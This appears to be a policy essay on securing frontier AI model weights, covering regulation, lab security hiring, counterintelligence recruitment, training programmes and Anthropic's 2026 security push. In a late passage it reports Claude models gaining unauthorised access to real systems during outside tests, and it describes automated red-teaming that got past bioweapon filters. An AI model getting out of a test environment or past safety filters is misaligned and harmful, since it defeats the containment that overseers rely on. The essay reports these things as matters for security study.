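Neuberger wants governments to require more, and some already require a little. None of the three main sets of rules fixes a security level.

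California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, which makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. But companies choose what to promise, and they have a reason to be vague, because committing to stop foreign intelligence services carries more legal risk than committing to "appropriate" security.

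SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights is a separate category of incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state might never qualify under it. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic proposed a broader rule that would require companies to report any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights within 15 days. Companies would also have to test their defences regularly against outsiders and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of problem they found and whether they had fixed them. Anthropic does not propose a fixed level of security, only that it be "scaled to the consequences of compromise".

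New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but, like California, lets developers decide how strong their defences should be.

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also describes specific protections, such as keeping a register of the devices that hold model weights and encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, though companies may use other measures that achieve the same ends. Signatories must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

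A draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. The final text instead lets each company define its own goal, as long as it accounts for its models' current and expected capabilities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Its requirement to cover insiders is in tension with ASL-3, which excludes insiders who can access the weights.

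## Who has been recruited and which people are still missing

The leading labs employ many more people who know how to guard against foreign spies and dishonest insiders than they did when Wasil wrote in 2023, though the public figures cover only parts of their security staff.

### Security professionals

In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of Jeffrey Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. In April 2023, a month after Wasil's post, the company hired Jason Clinton as its first head of security. According to Databricks' speaker profile *Jason Clinton*, he had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently defending the Chrome browser's infrastructure against "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded intruders who often work for states. By February 2024 Clinton led a few dozen people, and Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model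 weights* that the team would soon double.

A few dozen people would meet RAND's minimum of two dozen for SL3, but the 5% rule sets a higher minimum for a company with more than about 500 employees. Anthropic has kept hiring. The Stack reports that it hired Vitaly Gudanets, who had run cybersecurity at Netflix, as security chief, and that Clinton stayed on as deputy. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants, describes nine security teams. One works on firmware, the low-level software built into processors and network switches, and another investigates everything from outside attacks to insider threats. The guide is hosted outside Anthropic's website and gives no team sizes, so it is better evidence of the skills the company wants than of how many security staff it has.

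The most recent numbers are for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies and leakers. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, attributes the same counts to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs and adds that OpenAI's count rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. The Huxiu article's wording could mean job openings rather than hires. If Ma is right that they are hires, Anthropic has recruited 56 people for this work in three years.

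Some of the recruits come from intelligence agencies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to head corporate security (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Both companies also have former intelligence leaders as directors or advisers, including former NSA head Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board. Such directors and advisers can offer judgement and contacts, but they don't do the daily work of a security team.

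Anthropic had a specific reason to recruit investigators. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs and that it expected more to apply. RAND's experts had thought that only state operations had much chance of planting an employee.

Labs can also buy expertise from outside firms. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in testing AI models. The Information's *Special Report Series* described it in September 2025 as two years old. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. A firm like this adds to the supply of skilled people, but testing what a model can do is different work from guarding its weights.

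In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full-time. This is the closest thing to a count of the whole specialist field. About 30 to 40 of the 120 had worked on protecting weights and algorithms. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving had searched for a security expert for more than a year without finding one.

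Chaver made the estimate by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each were contributing, and called the investigation relatively shallow. The estimate still suggests that the field has grown. Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted in 2019 that demand would probably pass 25 specialists within ten years, and supply now seems to be above that. But the two figures cover different work, because the 2019 prediction included biosecurity and Chaver's estimate includes methods for checking what large computing clusters are doing. Chaver thinks the field still has far too few people.

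### People retraining

People who learned security because of worries about AI are harder to trace. Ladish described a gathering of about 100 people at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and a reading group that Clinton ran to train security engineers. More people were also approaching Ladish and 80,000 Hours about the work. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours published an interview with RAND's Sella Nevo, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and alongside it pointed listeners to a new analyst job at RAND and to its own career guide.

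*AI Security Bootcamp* has since run courses in two cities, which it advertised in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* and *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*. Heron, which specialises in information security careers, offers the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays people to develop a plan for a new organisation or team, and its first cohort is working on AI security.

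| Programme | Intended participants | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London, August 2025 | AI safety researchers and engineers who want to learn security | Four weeks | All expenses |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | 10 to 12 people, mainly security professionals who want to learn about AI | Seven days | Accommodation and course costs |
| Heron AI Security Fellowship, applications to December 2025 | Experienced security professionals, with or without AI experience | Four months, 8 to 30 hours a week | $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project |
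| Navigators Incubator | People from national security, AI labs, cloud or hardware companies, or related research | Six months to two years | Roughly the person's current salary, up to a cap |

All these sources are calls for applications, so they show which people the organisers want, but not how many participants later worked in a lab's security team. Only the London course is for AI researchers and engineers who know little about security. The others mostly look for experienced security people because, according to Coefficient Giving, most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the security background. Chaver also counts mid-career security engineers among the scarcest people.

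The labs seem to want experience too. Huxiu compares two OpenAI job advertisements. One from early 2024, for an insider-risk investigator, asked for at least three years' experience. A current one, for a senior investigator, asks for at least eight years and a US government security clearance. The second job is more senior, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but neither job is open to someone whose only preparation is a four-week course.

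Karnofsky advised newcomers to start in junior security jobs outside AI, and AI may be reducing the number of those jobs. In August 2025 The Information reported that one large IT company had cut half its incident response team after automating "grunt work". This is only one company, but if others do the same, generalists will find it harder to get the experience that labs require.

### Anthropic's 2026 reassignment

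In early April 2026, Anthropic decided that its normal security effort was not enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older monitoring methods could not handle, and it was adding computing infrastructure quickly.

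Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

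The changes were mostly basic work of the kind Ladish and Heim had called for in 2022. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic that hasn't been specifically allowed, and internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating. The company also retired old configurations, isolated running programs more strictly and logged more activity on individual machines.

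Much of this work needs the people who built the systems, so it does not follow that Anthropic was short of 150 security specialists. A security engineer can point out that an old shared service is dangerous, but needs the product team to explain what will break when it is turned off. Even a much larger security team would have needed much of the product engineers' time. A stronger sign of a specialist shortage is that Anthropic postponed its mock research environment to do this work first.

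The effort also missed a risk Wasil had raised, that AI might hack without human direction. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run in an outside organisation's environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. These incidents bore out Wasil's concern, although the testers had removed the models' usual safeguards and given them hacking exercises.

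In the July cases, someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them, but admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards. More engineers hardening Anthropic's own servers would not have fixed that. Somebody needed to ask early on what a model would do if an outside tester made a mistake, and thinking this way was part of what Wasil hoped security people would bring.

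### Whether people are the constraint

Ladish thought in 2024 that a lack of incentives was a large part of the problem. Model weights are valuable, so companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3, and some might reach SL4. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and understood from RAND that the necessary research might take five years. A company that spent that much on security would fall behind rivals that did not. Even if a few companies reached SL5, a thief could target the others.

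Anthropic paused most new features in 2026 without any law requiring it to, which counts against a crude version of this argument. Companies will sometimes give up commercial progress for security. But the effort was temporary, and it was small compared with Ladish's estimate of a third of the whole budget. If all 150 engineers worked on it for three months, that comes to less than 40 engineer-years. This figure overstates the security work, since some of them worked on reliability or privacy, but it also leaves out the researchers and the delayed products.

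Anthropic was also spending to protect itself against attacks it expected soon, which Ladish thought companies would do unprompted. Anthropic now says that slowing down across the field requires coordination between government and industry. That fits Ladish's view that a single company cannot accept all the disadvantages of caution while its competitors carry on.

Strong incentives may not be enough either. One of Ladish's own examples is the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion to develop. The US government had strong reasons to guard the designs, but China stole many of them by breaking into less secure companies involved in the project. Labs also depend on many outside suppliers.

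OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some employees had raised concerns about its security practices long before the recent hiring, and even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). If these sources are right, OpenAI already had people who could see weaknesses, and the harder part was getting the company to act.

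The main constraint on ordinary hardening has probably been how much of the whole company's time its leaders will give to security. Money and priorities matter at SL4 and SL5 too, but those levels also require skills that product engineers can't learn in a few months.

### AI as a substitute for security staff

AI might do some of the work of the missing security staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system for red-teaming, or attacking your own defences to find their weaknesses. Anthropic compared it with people who had tried, for rewards, to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months.

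That striking result reveals little about defending a network. Someone attacking a filter can try many prompts and quickly see which ones work, while an intruder in a company's network has to get through many different systems with little feedback, and one mistake may set off an alarm. The contest also tested only attack. Defenders have to fix the weaknesses they find without stopping everyone else's work, and they must also deal with bribery, fake job applicants and stolen disks.

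Some evidence is closer to the real job. Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI, and to review changes to infrastructure code. Its recruitment notice *AI Security Fellow* says that Claude can outperform human teams in some cybersecurity competitions and has helped the company find flaws in its own code. Anthropic also wants AI, by January 2027, to search central records of all its critical development work for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

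AI is also creating security work. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes about 80% of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Reviews and monitoring have had to grow at a similar pace, so some of the security work that AI does only makes up for the extra code it produces.

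Automated checks also leave decisions for people. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training exercises for its models in early 2026, a human had to judge each case. The faults began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. A security team with many automated alarms could easily have the same trouble, though these were faults in training rather than break-ins.

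### The scarcest roles

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for insider-risk and counterintelligence staff. Huxiu reports that most salaries for this work are between $200,000 and $500,000, and that the top corporate security chiefs earn $1 million to $4 million in total, including shares. It also cites a former US Secret Service agent who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find enough people. This is only one person's view, but it matters because the labs could be recruiting more people and filling their posts easily.

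A calculation by Nevo shows why labs need these people but cannot solve the problem by hiring alone. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. With 20 employees, it falls to about a third. Cutting access therefore reduces the risk even if the company learns nothing more about its staff. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers called for tighter controls on employee access after the recording device turned up at OpenAI.

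Screening staff is harder for a company than for a government, because employment law limits what a company can ask candidates. Ladish therefore wanted the government to help. But government vetting also has risks. Chinese state hackers once stole about 22 million US personnel records, including private details about debts and relationships that a spy could use for blackmail.

The case for a shortage of hardware specialists rests more on expert opinion. Chaver lists people with deep AI hardware and infrastructure experience among the main bottlenecks. Nevo described the software behind machine learning as "shockingly insecure" and said that firmware for AI chips usually goes unaudited. Anthropic's guide for applicants includes two hardware security teams, but there are no public figures for how many of these specialists the labs employ or how long it takes to find them.

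There is good evidence that demand for physical security is growing, but little evidence of a staff shortage. Ladish pointed out that network security is worthless if someone can walk into a data centre and take the drives. Anthropic's goals for data centre security date only from October 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta keeps other employees out of the building where its most advanced AI team works. Guarding and building security are established trades, so these posts may be easier to fill than the others, unless they require experience protecting classified sites.

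People who know how states attack are probably scarcer. A lab needs at least ten of them to meet RAND's benchmark for SL4. Ladish thought that governments employed the best attackers and technology companies the best defenders, and that even the top commercial testers were well short of a capable state. Testers also can't legally plant spies or threaten a supplier's staff. Technology companies can outbid governments for people who know state methods, but the supply is limited. Coefficient Giving is looking for people with experience in intelligence, offensive security and building SL5 facilities, and tells applicants that they will belong to "a very small pool of people qualified" for the work.
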